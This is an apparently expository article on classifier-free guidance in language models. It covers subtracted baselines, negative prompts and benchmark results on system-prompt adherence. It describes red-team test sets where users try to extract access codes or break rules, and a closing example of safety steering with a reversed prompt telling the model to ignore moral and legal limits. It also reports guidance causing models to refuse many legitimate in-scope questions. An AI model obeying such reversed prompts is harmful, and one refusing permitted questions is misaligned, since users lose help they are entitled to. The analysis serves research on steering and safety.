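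Other work applies the same tools to related problems. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses particles to combine a language model with constraints on the whole text. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes efforts to raise the probability of a complete text to a power, which is the whole-text version of lowering the temperature. For diffusion models, *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) refers to the "Feynman–Kac correctors" of Skreta and colleagues, a method for sampling from product distributions.

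Guidance above γ = 1 would be a harder case than the products Chan and colleagues tested, because its normalizers have no upper limit. In the four-token example, the normalizer Z rises from 2.2 at γ = 2 to 102 at γ = 3, almost entirely because of token D, whose likelihood ratio is 100. A particle that reached such a position would outweigh nearly all the others, even if D's ratio was that high only because of a small error in a tiny probability. More particles would not fix this, since the whole-text target itself gives more probability to texts that reach that position.

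Long texts add to the difficulty. Chan and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and sampling distributions. For top-k and top-p sampling, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) proved in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* that the divergence between the token-wise and whole-text versions can grow in proportion to text length. If guidance behaves similarly, ten particles might be enough for a short answer but far too few for an essay.

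The whole-text version isn't certain to produce better writing, either. Gareev and colleagues compared the two versions of top-k and top-p on open Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. To approximate the whole-text version, they drew 500 candidate texts in turn, accepting or rejecting each one according to its probability. In most settings, the resulting texts resembled human writing less than those from ordinary token-wise sampling did, and the token-wise texts were longer and less repetitive. They concluded that the distortion from rescaling at every step is part of why top-k and top-p work. Their experiments didn't include guidance, but they are a good reason not to treat the whole-text formula as the ideal.

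### A limit on the total push

Token-wise guidance doesn't look ahead, but it responds to what the model has already written, because the unprompted run also has the reply so far as input. After "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!", the unprompted run can predict more enthusiasm even without the instruction. Its predictions are then closer to the prompted run's, so guidance has a smaller difference to amplify.

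For an exactly Bayesian model, this effect puts a firm limit on guidance. In such a model, the unprompted predictions are the average of the prompted predictions over all possible prompts, weighted by how probable each prompt is given the text so far. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of all the tokens in a text then gives

P(w|c) / P(w) = p(c|w) / p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of the prompt before any text appears and p(c|w) its probability after the text w. Since p(c|w) can't exceed 1, the product of the ratios can't exceed 1/p(c). Guidance raises this product to the power γ−1 and then divides by normalizers that are at least 1. It can therefore never make a text more than (1/p(c))^(γ−1) times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling.

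Prompts that lead to the same replies count together, so this ceiling depends on the probability of any prompt asking for enthusiasm, not the far smaller probability of a long prompt's exact wording. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for enthusiasm. The ratios can then multiply to at most 1,000. If the opening words of the reply raise the probability of such a prompt to 50%, their ratios have already multiplied to 500, and the rest of the reply can add at most a factor of 2. If the reply turns dry again, that probability falls and enthusiastic words regain their high ratios. In a Bayesian model, guidance would therefore fade once the prompt was clear from the text and return if the text drifted.

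Real models satisfy this only roughly. The two predictions come from the same network reading different contexts, and ordinary training does not force one to be the exact average of the other. If the unprompted run fails to pick up the style of the reply, the ratios can stay above 1 long after the prompt has become obvious, and guidance continues to favor the tokens that fit the prompt.

The limit also depends on subtracting the predictions made with no prompt. With a negative prompt n in their place, the product of the ratios measures how far the text has shifted the odds between the two prompts:

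P(w|c) / P(w|n) = [p(c|w) / p(n|w)] / [p(c) / p(n)]

As the text rules out the negative prompt, p(n|w) approaches zero and the product can grow without limit, even in an exactly Bayesian model.

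## What is subtracted: no prompt, a default prompt or a negative prompt

Guidance amplifies the difference between two sets of predictions, so its effect depends on the subtracted distribution as much as on the prompt. Suppose a chatbot's system prompt is "Answer sadly and in French." With that prompt, the model gives "Hélas" a probability of 10% as the opening word and "Bonjour" 30%. With no prompt, French openings are rare, and the probabilities are 0.01% and 0.03%. The prompt makes both words 1,000 times as likely, so guidance raises both relative to English words, and "Bonjour" stays three times as likely as "Hélas".

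Now suppose the subtracted run has a prompt that asks for French but doesn't mention sadness. It might give "Hélas" 1% and "Bonjour" 60%. The ratios are 10 and 0.5, so at γ = 2 "Hélas" becomes almost seven times as likely as "Bonjour". Guidance now amplifies the sadness, whereas it amplified the French when the subtracted run had no prompt.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is no prompt, but a model needs at least one token of input to predict the next. In their benchmark tests, Sanchez and colleagues therefore started the unprompted run from the prompt's last token. If a prompt ends in "Paris, France", the unprompted run starts from "France". Both runs continue from the same word, so guidance does little to boost a token just because it fits grammatically after that word.

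With this baseline, guidance amplifies everything else the prompt contributes, including its topic, language, format and instructions. That is often too broad for a chatbot, because an operator who wants the model to follow its system prompt more closely may not want to amplify the user's message as well, particularly if the two conflict.

The alternative is to keep the conversation and remove only the part to be amplified, which could be the whole system prompt or only its rules. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes a test case where this choice could matter. The system prompt describes an expert writer of cold sales emails who must not engage with other topics. A user who can't cancel an Apple TV subscription asks for a cold email to Tim Cook, and Llama 3.1 8B writes it, breaking the rule. Subtracting a run with only the user's message would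 amplify the whole system prompt, including the role of email writer, which might make the unwanted email more likely. Keeping the role in both runs would amplify only the rule against other topics.

Another option is to subtract the predictions made under a default system prompt, as Sanchez and colleagues did in their chatbot study. The model's default prompt asked for "an appropriate response". The edited prompt was identical except that it asked for, for example, "a sad response", so guidance amplified the effect of changing that one word.

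Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, use a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" for a different reason. They describe a model told to play a six-year-old that still gave the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. They attribute this to the training that makes chatbots helpful and articulate, which leaves a habit that instructions to behave otherwise don't fully overcome. The default prompt brings out this habit in the subtracted run, so guidance pushes against it. Some chat software inserts a default system prompt when the operator supplies none, so removing the system prompt there gives the same baseline.

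The subtracted run can also use a negative prompt, which describes the unwanted output. Sanchez and colleagues included this option in their formula, and Dong and colleagues also allow it. *PromptCD* (2026) pairs a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it. The rationale is that predictions under the encouraging prompt mix the wanted behaviour with the model's general biases, while those under the discouraging prompt contain mostly the biases, so subtracting the second from the first should leave the behaviour.

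### Whether language models have an unconditional distribution

Models built for guidance usually learn to generate without a prompt, as image models do when some of their labels are blanked out in training. *GEPARD* (2026), a paper on a speech model that generates its output token by token, reports replacing the real prefix with a learned blank one with 15% probability, and states that guidance cannot work without this exposure. *Learnable Classifier-Free Guidance Null Embeddings for Enhanced Controllable Speech Synthesis* (2026) also uses learned blank inputs, arguing that they give a more stable baseline than a fixed blank.

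Ordinary language models get no such training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, therefore argue that these models have no well-defined unconditional distribution and that empty prompts are "poorly calibrated". Errors in the subtracted distribution matter because guidance raises them to the power γ−1. If the unprompted run makes a token ten times less likely than it should be, the token's guided weight is too large by a factor of 10^(γ−1), which is about 3 at γ = 1.5, 10 at γ = 2 and 100 at γ = 3.

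Sanchez and colleagues argue that pretraining already teaches a model to work without a prompt, because it includes text whose beginning is missing. This is a good argument for a base model, which is trained only to continue text, because the unprompted run gives it the same kind of input. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because developers train chatbots further on conversations in which a question precedes every answer, so an answer with no question before it is an unusual input. Subtracting a default prompt, or the same conversation without its system prompt, largely avoids the problem because both runs have an ordinary conversation as input.

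Even a well-calibrated unprompted run may be the wrong reference point, because without a prompt, a language model's predictions average over every kind of text it has learned. In *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026) argue that the "unconditional" run should instead use a neutral prompt that explains the task without the condition. They compare this setup to an image model trained on handwritten digits, which still draws a digit when it has no label.

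Their own language model is a masked diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in the tokens over several steps. The usual unconditional input for such a model is a prompt consisting only of masks. *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* (2025) replaces the prompt with randomly chosen tokens instead of masks. "Unconditional" can therefore refer to different inputs, and a value of γ that works with one may not suit another.

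Yang and colleagues build the subtracted run by adding a short cue, "OUTPUT ERROR", to the end of the existing text. The standard guidance they compare against uses the same cue, so their experiments don't settle how badly an empty prompt performs. They also tried other cues on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, in tests of science questions, mathematics and code. Negative cues such as "Invalid Logic" worked better than positive ones such as "Valid Logic". Meaningless cues such as "apple" worked less well than the error cues, but still better than no guidance.

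If subtracting "apple" helps, the meaning of the cue can't explain the whole gain. Yang and colleagues don't explain the effect. Any interruption may make the model's predictions slightly worse, and guidance then pushes away from the worse predictions.

### Related methods with other baselines

Contrastive decoding deliberately subtracts worse predictions. It gives the same text to a large model and a small one, and favours tokens that the large model rates more highly than the small one does. The rationale, according to *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023), is that small models are more prone to faults such as made-up facts. Because both models get the same prompt, the method amplifies whatever the large model does better, whether or not it relates to the prompt.

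*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, groups several such techniques under one formula, which adds α times the difference between two sets of logits to the preferred set, so γ is 1 + α. The techniques differ mainly in where the subtracted predictions come from.

| Method | Source of the subtracted predictions | What it amplifies |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | The same model with the prompt removed or changed | The effect of the prompt, or of the changed part |
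| Contrastive decoding | A smaller model with the same prompt | The larger model's advantage |
| Context-aware decoding | The same model with the question but not the document | The influence of the document |
| Instructive decoding | The same model with a corrupted instruction | The effect of the intact instruction |
| DExperts | A model trained on unwanted text, such as toxic comments | Features that set wanted text apart from unwanted text |

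Context-aware decoding is a form of guidance that treats the document as the prompt and keeps the question in both runs. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant that uses irrelevant passages as negative examples, so that the contrast depends on a document's relevance and not just its presence. The ROSE method similarly uses reversed safety prompts as negative prompts.

DExperts uses two specialised models, an expert trained on wanted text and an anti-expert trained on unwanted text. It adds the difference between their logits to those of a third, general model. The anti-expert can capture a style that is hard to describe in a prompt, but someone has to collect the examples and train it.

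The methods also vary in strength. Contrastive decoding originally scored tokens by the logarithm of the ratio alone, which is the limit of guidance as γ goes to infinity. This works only because a plausibility threshold first removes the tokens to which the large model assigns low probability.

Yang and colleagues compared standard guidance with contrastive decoding on the model Ling-mini-2.0, using problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Accuracy was 60% without either method and 65% with guidance at γ = 1.5. Contrastive decoding also reached 65% when the subtracted logits had a weight of 0.5, but fell to 3.3% at a weight of 1.5. The large model's logits had a weight of 1, so at 1.5 the subtracted logits outweighed the logits they were meant to correct.

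### Whether a negative prompt means "not"

Telling a model what to avoid can backfire because the instruction has to name it. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that was asked which red berries grow on small green bushes and told not to use the word "raspberries". It ranked that word first, although the word had not been among its predictions without the ban. Larger, newer models handle such instructions better. In a negative prompt, naming the unwanted thing helps because it raises that thing's probability in the run that guidance subtracts.

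Even with a negative prompt, the model can still produce tokens related to the subject to be avoided. Guidance changes the odds between two tokens only if their likelihood ratios differ. If each token is as likely under the prompt as under the negative prompt, both ratios are 1 and guidance does not change the odds between them, even if one of them belongs to that subject.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which a model has to describe a dragon in one very concise paragraph, with "Describe its flying ability" as the negative prompt. Without guidance, the dragon has wings and is "capable of flight". With guidance, it is "capable of breathing fire" but still has wings. This is probably because dragons usually have wings under either prompt, so the ratio of the word's probabilities under the two prompts is near 1. After "capable of", the negative prompt makes "flight" much more likely,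 so guidance penalizes it. The negative prompt therefore removes flight from the description but not the wings.

The dragon also went from symbolizing "ancient magic" to "wisdom", a change with no obvious connection to flying. This is one example chosen by the researchers, and a small change early in a text can alter everything after it. Still, we should expect such side effects, because guidance amplifies every difference between the two prompts. The negative prompt lacks the request for a concise paragraph, so guidance would also amplify concision.

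Whatever the two prompts share largely cancels, so a careful negative prompt repeats the original, including its topic and format, and adds only the unwanted feature. If the negative prompt is unrelated to the task, very little cancels. For example, a recipe request with a negative prompt about tax law would push the model away from legal vocabulary that it was never going to use. It would also add noise to the choice of ingredients, because the ratios for the words the model might use would depend on how often each one appears in writing about tax.

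Guidance can also affect harmless words more strongly than unwanted ones. Koulischer and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for cheese with one that ruled it out, and measured how each token changed the estimated probability that a sentence about dairy products would concern cheese. "Cheddar" raised the logarithm of the estimate by 2.4, while "yogurt" lowered it by 6.8. Subtracting the cheese prompt would therefore promote "yogurt" much more than it suppressed "cheddar".

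#### Comparing guidance with an exact "not"

Probability theory has its own version of "not", and it uses ordinary subtraction instead of a ratio. Suppose a model is writing about drinks and should avoid wine. Let π be the probability, given the text so far, that the finished text will concern wine. The neutral predictions are then a mixture of those for texts with and without wine:

p(x) = π · p(x|wine) + (1−π) · p(x|not wine)

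Rearranging gives the predictions for a text without wine:

p(x|not wine) = [p(x) − π · p(x|wine)] / (1−π)

The table applies this formula to four made-up probabilities, with π = 1/3, and compares the results with those of guidance that uses the wine prompt as the negative prompt. Kvass is a fermented drink made from bread.

| Next word | Neutral prompt | Wine prompt | Exact "not" | Guidance, γ = 2 |
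|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine | 30% | 90% | 0% | 1.7% |
| beer | 40% | 6% | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| tea | 29% | 3.99% | 41.5% | 35.9% |
| kvass | 1% | 0.01% | 1.5% | 17.0% |

The exact "not" removes "wine" and leaves the other words in almost the same proportions. Guidance leaves "wine" a small probability. It also makes "kvass" 17 times as likely, only because the wine prompt makes "kvass" extremely unlikely.

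The exact version also adapts to the text. Once a sentence is clearly about tea, π is close to zero and the correction disappears, while guidance with a fixed γ keeps pushing the text away from the wine prompt. Because π is unknown, Koulischer and colleagues estimate it during generation by adding up the log ratios of the tokens already chosen. The estimate can react only after an informative token has appeared, which they consider a real shortcoming.

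They compared the two approaches with the masked diffusion model LLaDA-8B on Cognac, a benchmark that asks for sentences about a topic but forbids one of its subcategories. The neutral prompt didn't mention the forbidden subcategory, and the negative prompt added an instruction to include it. They also tested simply telling the model to avoid the subcategory.

| Method | Correct | Forbidden category appears | Off topic or malformed |
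|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt only | 70% ± 3 | 23% ± 3 | 7% ± 2 |
| Instruction to avoid the category | 79% ± 3 | 10% ± 2 | 11% ± 2 |
| Guidance with a negative prompt | 81% ± 2 | 6% ± 1 | 13% ± 2 |
| "Not" with an estimated π | 79% ± 3 | 8% ± 2 | 14% ± 2 |

The two subtraction methods performed equally well on text, within the stated margins. The texts were short, which may have limited the benefit of the "not" method's ability to fade out. Koulischer and colleagues recommend ordinary negative guidance for text because it has one setting to tune instead of three. On images and antibody sequences, the "not" method gave a better balance between avoiding the unwanted class and keeping output quality.

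Neither method clearly produced a larger share of correct answers than the plain instruction. Guidance produced fewer sentences that mentioned the forbidden category, but slightly more that were off topic or malformed. The check for the forbidden category relied on matching words from a lexical database, so it could have missed indirect references.

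## Evidence on prompt adherence and task accuracy

Guidance should help when a model gives its prompt too little weight. Sanchez and colleagues first tested this on short questions with known answers, where better use of the prompt should raise accuracy. They then tested whether guidance made a chatbot follow its system prompt more closely. Later studies repeated the system-prompt test on newer chatbots, with mixed results.

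### Short questions with known answers

Sanchez and colleagues tested 15 base models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families, the largest of which was Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. They ran each model on nine standard benchmarks at γ = 1 and again at γ = 1.5, with no worked examples in the prompt. Most answers were one or two tokens long, so the results provide little evidence about longer writing.

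| Benchmark | Task | Models that gained, out of 15 | LLaMA-7B, γ = 1 → 1.5 | LLaMA-65B, γ = 1 → 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 15 | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 15 | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
| ARC-easy | School science questions | 15 | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation of a scene | 15 | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
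| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 14 | 77.4 → 79.8 | 82.3 → 82.6 |
| ARC-challenge | Harder school science questions | 11 | 41.5 → 43.9 | 55.6 → 59.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 10 | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 6 | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande | Work out which of two things a sentence refers to | 0 | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

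The largest gains came on LAMBADA, which suits guidance unusually well. Its passages were chosen so that people can guess the last word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. The subtracted run saw only the passage's last token, so guidance favoured words that fit the whole passage.

Sanchez and colleagues point out that LLaMA-7B with guidance beat PaLM-540B, a Google model with about 77 times as many parameters, whose 77.9% was the best previous result without worked examples. But LLaMA-65B scored 79.1% without guidance, so part of the improvement over PaLM comes from the LLaMA models themselves. The gain from guidance also shrank as models improved, from 14.6 points for the smallest Pythia model to 4.9 for LLaMA-65B.

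The paper names ARC-challenge and WinoGrande as exceptions but doesn't explain them. The ARC-challenge exception is probably noise. The four models that lost accuracy had scored between 23.5% and 25.1% without guidance, about what guessing among four answers would give, and every LLaMA model gained. The WinoGrande exception is harder to attribute to noise. A drop of one or two points in a single model could be chance, but all 15 models lost accuracy.

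The table also shows losses that the paper does not discuss. All four LLaMA models did worse with guidance on both BoolQ and TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, every model with at least 2.8 billion parameters lost accuracy and no smaller model did. One possible reason is that guidance can make a model attend more to the question but can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned. A small model that often fails to use the question properly may gain from the extra emphasis. A larger model already uses the question well, so guidance may mainly promote rarer, wrong answers with high likelihood ratios.

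Sanchez and colleagues also found small gains in code and arithmetic at low strengths, which turned into losses as γ rose.

### A blind test of a chatbot

For their chatbot study, Sanchez and colleagues wrote 25 system prompts, such as a request for a sad response, and 46 user prompts. For each of 1,740 random combinations of the two, the GPT4All chatbot produced one reply with ordinary sampling and one with guidance at a random whole-number strength from 1 to 6. The subtracted run used the chatbot's default system prompt. Volunteers who didn't know which reply was which chose the one that better followed the system prompt and, separately, the one that better answered the user.

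The study collected 611 votes from 71 people. Preference for guided replies at following the system prompt peaked at 75%, at γ = 3. At the same strength, guided replies won 52% of the time on relevance to the user's prompt, so the extra emphasis on the system prompt did not visibly reduce relevance. Relevance began to decline at γ = 4.

The 611 votes were spread over six strengths, or about 100 per strength. If each vote covered both questions, the margin of error on the 75% is about 8 or 9 points. The preference for guidance is well beyond chance, but the best strength could easily be 2 or 4. The margin on the 52% is about 10 points, so the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of relevance.

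Preference votes also don't measure how often replies satisfy the prompt. A voter might choose the guided reply because it was slightly sadder, even if neither reply was sad enough.

The best strength in the chatbot study was twice the one in the benchmark tests. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Sanchez and colleagues report that the best γ was below 2 for most prompts, but not for negative prompting. The difference may be due to the subtracted system prompt in the chatbot study, which was almost identical to the other system prompt. Many of the likelihood ratios were therefore probably close to 1 and needed a larger exponent to have a noticeable effect.

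The peer-reviewed version adds a comparison with FUDGE, an earlier method that steers text with a separate classifier, much as classifier guidance steers images. Both methods were used to make GPT-2 write with positive sentiment, with "That was a good movie!" as the prompt for classifier-free guidance. A second classifier scored the output. Classifier-free guidance increased the likelihood of a positive classification by 0.312, compared with 0.065 for FUDGE. Sanchez and colleagues tuned γ for the highest score that kept the text fluent, and they acknowledge that a classifier may be better when nobody can find a good prompt for the desired quality.

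### Is guidance a substitute for instruction tuning?

Most of these results come from base models, while most people use models that have gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to rely on its prompt. If guidance had the same effect, it would add little to a modern chatbot.

Sanchez and colleagues compared the base version of Falcon-7B, with and without guidance, to the instruction-tuned version. Guidance lowered the base model's entropy to roughly the level of the instruction-tuned model, so guidance and instruction tuning narrowed the choice of next token by a similar amount. But the sets of tokens that made up the top 90% of the probability under the two methods had little overlap.

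The researchers also computed perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, and checked whether the same texts had high perplexity in all three set-ups.

| Pair compared | Correlation of perplexities |
|---|---|
| Base model and base model with guidance | 0.94 |
| Base model and instruction-tuned model | 0.83 |
| Base model with guidance and instruction-tuned model | 0.70 |

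By this measure, guidance moved the base model further from the instruction-tuned one, with the score falling from 0.83 to 0.70. If guidance imitated instruction tuning, it should have brought the two models closer.

The 2023 version of the paper found that the two methods agreed slightly more on longer prompts. The correlation was only 0.05, which is statistically significant in such a large sample but too weak to be useful. The peer-reviewed version emphasizes the similarity more and cites correlations above 0.7. However, the 0.7 in its table is the correlation between the two methods' perplexities. It indicates that both methods tend to have higher perplexity on the same texts, but they could still assign the highest probability to different words.

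Sanchez and colleagues conclude in both versions of their paper that guidance might complement instruction tuning. Their Falcon comparison doesn't test this, because they didn't apply guidance to the tuned model in that experiment.

### System prompts in an instruction-tuned model

Mu and colleagues tested guidance on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. They raised γ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and used a plausibility threshold of 0.1, which removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In most tests, the subtracted run received the user's messages without the system prompt.

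They used five groups of tests:

- The distractor tests are 504 conversations that contain 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. The model has to stick to its system prompt instead of continuing the pattern.
- The handwritten tests are 239 messages that either fit or conflict with a realistic system prompt. About half of these tests also ban a list of words.
- System-IFEval puts precise requirements, such as a limit on words in capital letters, in the system prompt and the task itself in the user's message. A program checks the result.
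- S-RULES gives the model rules for simple games and security tasks, and the user tries to get it to break them.
- TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players tried to trick a model into revealing an access code or granting access without it. The model must also grant access when the code is correct.

GPT-4o judged the distractor and handwritten tests, and its verdicts agreed with the researchers' own on 94% of a sample of 134 replies.

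Mu and colleagues also trained a second version of the model. They fine-tuned it on conversations with realistic system prompts, then applied preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies to the same message. The table shows the percentage of tests that each version passed, with 95% confidence intervals. The best γ is the one that scored highest on that test.

| Test | Original model, γ = 1 | Original model, best γ | Further-trained model, γ = 1 | Further-trained model, best γ |
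|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 63.3 (58.9–67.5) | 78.8 (75.0–82.3) at 1.6 | 81.3 (78.0–84.7) | 83.9 (80.8–87.1) at 2.0 |
| System-IFEval | 66.6 (62.3–70.9) | 77.2 (73.4–81.1) at 1.9 | 84.0 (80.6–87.2) | 85.1 (81.7–88.3) at 1.5 |
| Handwritten | 51.9 (45.6–58.2) | 57.7 (51.5–64.0) at 1.7 | 66.5 (60.7–72.4) | 68.2 (62.3–74.1) at 1.3 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 (51.0–59.8) | 61.0 (56.6–65.3) at 2.0 | 77.8 (73.9–81.7) | 79.7 (75.9–83.4) at 1.2 |
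| S-RULES | 62.3 (60.3–64.4) | 64.0 (61.9–66.1) at 1.6 | 85.3 (83.4–87.1) | 86.6 (84.7–88.4) at 1.2 |

For the original model, the gains on the distractor tests and System-IFEval are too large to be due to chance. Picking the best of ten strengths after seeing the scores exaggerates any gain, but not by much here, since the model still scored 78.2% on the distractor tests and 75.5% on System-IFEval with γ fixed at 1.5. The improvement on TensorTrust is smaller, but it grew almost steadily with γ, which makes it more believable than the overlapping intervals suggest. The evidence from the handwritten tests is weaker.

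The distractor tests probably gained most because subtracting the predictions made without the system prompt removes much of the examples' influence. After 20 examples of translation, a run without the system prompt predicts another translation with great confidence. The run with the system prompt also leans toward a translation, but the prompt makes that answer less likely.

Guidance barely changed scores on S-RULES. One test is a guessing game in which the secret answer is "submarine" and the rules forbid repeating it. Mu and colleagues tried subtracting a run with the same game but no rules, and also a run with no system prompt. Across both versions and every guidance strength, scores stayed between 60.7% and 64.0%. A summary table in the paper makes the gain look much larger because it compares the best guided score with a 54.9% baseline from a separate run. Within a single set of runs,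 which is a fairer comparison, the score rose from 62.3% to 64.0%.

Guidance did better than the other methods Mu and colleagues tried that did not retrain the original model. Asking the model to check and edit its own reply raised the distractor score from 61.9% to 69.8%, but lowered the S-RULES score from 54.9% to 50.5%. Directly increasing the model's attention to the system prompt had little effect.

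### Why further training left so little to gain

After further training, guidance added at most 2.6 points on any of the five tests, and the intervals overlap on all five. Training may have already taught the model what guidance had been adding, or the trained model may have been closer to the maximum score, with less room to improve.

The trained model had less room to improve, which explains some of its smaller gain from guidance but probably not all. On the distractor tests, guidance removed 42% of the original model's failures but only 14% of the trained model's. On System-IFEval, the figures were 32% and 7%. The trained model still failed a third of the handwritten tests, so it had about as much room to improve there as the original model had on System-IFEval, yet it gained only 1.7 points. Its remaining failures may have been harder to fix, which would weaken this argument.

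The original model's result on S-RULES is also evidence against an explanation based only on room for improvement. The model failed more than a third of those tests, and guidance barely helped. Training then raised the score by 23 points, so a model of that size can clearly do better on the task.

The better explanation seems to be that guidance and training partly overlap. On the distractor tests, guidance brought the original model to 78.8%, close to the 81.3% that training achieved, so on those tests the model apparently already had the right tendency but expressed it too weakly. On S-RULES, the model may not have learned reliably enough that the rules take priority over the user's requests, in which case guidance had little to amplify. Mu and colleagues similarly suggest that guidance may strengthen the model's existing mechanisms for obeying system prompts.

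This interpretation is based on one model and one training recipe. Properly separating the two explanations would require testing several models with similar scores but different training.

### Tests from 2026

Dong and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They applied guidance to five instruction-tuned models, subtracting predictions made under a default "helpful assistant" prompt. They used two tests, a version of IFEval that puts the requirements in the system prompt, as System-IFEval does, and OffTopicEval. In OffTopicEval, the model is told to serve only one field, such as medicine, and is scored on how often it accepts questions within that field and refuses others. The figures are percentages.

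| Model | IFEval, γ = 1 | IFEval, γ = 2 | IFEval, γ = 3 | Relevant questions accepted, γ = 1 → 2 | Off-topic questions refused, γ = 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 60.3 | 53.3 → 36.5 | 65.5 → 76.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 88.8 → 83.8 | 33.1 → 46.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 65.6 | 90.4 → 79.9 | 51.9 → 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 | 98.9 → 72.5 | 17.9 → 60.6 |
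| Olmo 32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 73.9 | 80.3 → 66.0 | 50.3 → 75.5 |

The paper reports an average IFEval gain of 5.2 points at γ = 2, but the figures in its table average 3.1. Most of that gain comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that Mu and colleagues used. The other four models gained 1.7 points on average. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the uncertainty in a similar test by Mu and colleagues was about ±4 points. At γ = 3, four of the five models did worse than without guidance.

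A model's starting score is a poor predictor of how much it gains from guidance. Qwen 2.5 7B started lowest and gained 1.2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B started 8 points higher and gained 8.5. These numbers don't support Dong and colleagues' claim that models with lower starting scores benefited most, either. They again suggest that the model's training matters more. The strongest evidence for guidance on precise instructions therefore comes from a single model released in 2024.

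The gains on OffTopicEval are larger, but every model refused more of the questions it was supposed to answer as well as more off-topic ones. The paper claims that acceptance of relevant questions stays stable or rises, but its table contradicts this. At γ = 2, Llama 3.1 8B rejected more than a quarter of the relevant questions, up from about 1%. Most models still improved on the benchmark's combined score, but Qwen 2.5 7B got worse.

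Over-refusal is a predictable side effect of the guidance formula. A prompt that restricts a model to medicine makes the opening words of a refusal more likely than a general assistant prompt does. Guidance amplifies that difference even when the question is about medicine, unless the model would already answer under both prompts.

Guidance had its clearest effect when the system prompt required behavior that ordinary chatbot training discourages. Dong and colleagues told models to answer mathematics questions as a student who struggles with the subject. Without guidance, Qwen 2.5 14B did not adopt the role and answered 91% of the questions correctly. At γ = 2, its accuracy fell to 31.5%.

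Broken output would also lower accuracy, so the weak student's scores should be compared with those of the same model playing a highly proficient student. The proficient student's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90% at γ = 2, which suggests that the model was following its role. At γ = 3, the weak student's accuracy fell to 11% and the proficient student's to 75.5%, so guidance was damaging the model's mathematics as well as strengthening the role.

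Models also moved closer to a requested reading level. When asked to write as people of various ages, Qwen 2.5 14B missed the target by an average of 3.4 school grades at γ = 1 and 2.1 at γ = 2.

Averages like these can hide opposite effects on individual prompts. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) tested a masked diffusion model on 13 sets of prompts and found that in every set, guidance helped on some prompts, harmed on others and made no difference to success on the rest.

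Guidance measures how the system prompt changes a token's probability, but not whether the token satisfies the prompt. To address this remaining weakness, *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) adds a small network trained on pairs of replies, one of which follows a system prompt better than the other. At each step, the method adds two terms to the logits of the model's most likely tokens. One is the network's score for how well the token fits the system prompt. The other is the guidance term, which is the difference between the token's logits under the real system prompt and under a neutral one.

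GPT-4o mini scored how well replies followed the system prompt on a five-point scale. The score for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.91 to 4.32, and the score for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B rose from 3.25 to 3.95. These scores reflect both terms together, so they don't measure the benefit of guidance alone. Kim and colleagues report that the two terms provide complementary signals.

All of these experiments used open models, because guidance needs access to the logits. Some closed models already follow system prompts far better than the open models that gained most from guidance. In tests by Mu and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.8% on System-IFEval and 93.5% on S-RULES without guidance, while the original Llama 3.1 8B scored at most 77.2% and 64.0% with it.

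## Safety steering with a subtracted prompt

Many operators use a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful but to refuse harmful requests. Guidance can strengthen the prompt's effect, usually with a negative prompt that invites harmful answers.

### How subtraction produces a refusal

Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb. The software runs the model once with a safety prompt and once with a reversed prompt, which tells the model to ignore moral and legal limits. The table gives made-up probabilities for the first word of the reply.

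| First word | Safety prompt | Reversed prompt | Likelihood ratio | Guidance, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 30% | 2% | 15 | 89.6% |
| Sure | 50% | 78% | 0.64 | 6.4% |
| Here | 20% | 20% | 1 | 4.0% |

With the safety prompt alone, the most likely opening is "Sure", and greedy decoding would start to answer the question. "Sorry" is also plausible with the safety prompt but far less likely with the reversed prompt. Its likelihood ratio is therefore high, and guidance makes it the most likely opening.

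The first few tokens probably matter most because they largely determine the rest of the reply. Once a reply begins "Sorry, I can't", even the reversed run will often continue the refusal, so there is little difference between the runs for guidance to amplify. Likewise, even the run with the safety prompt may continue to answer after "Sure, here are the steps".

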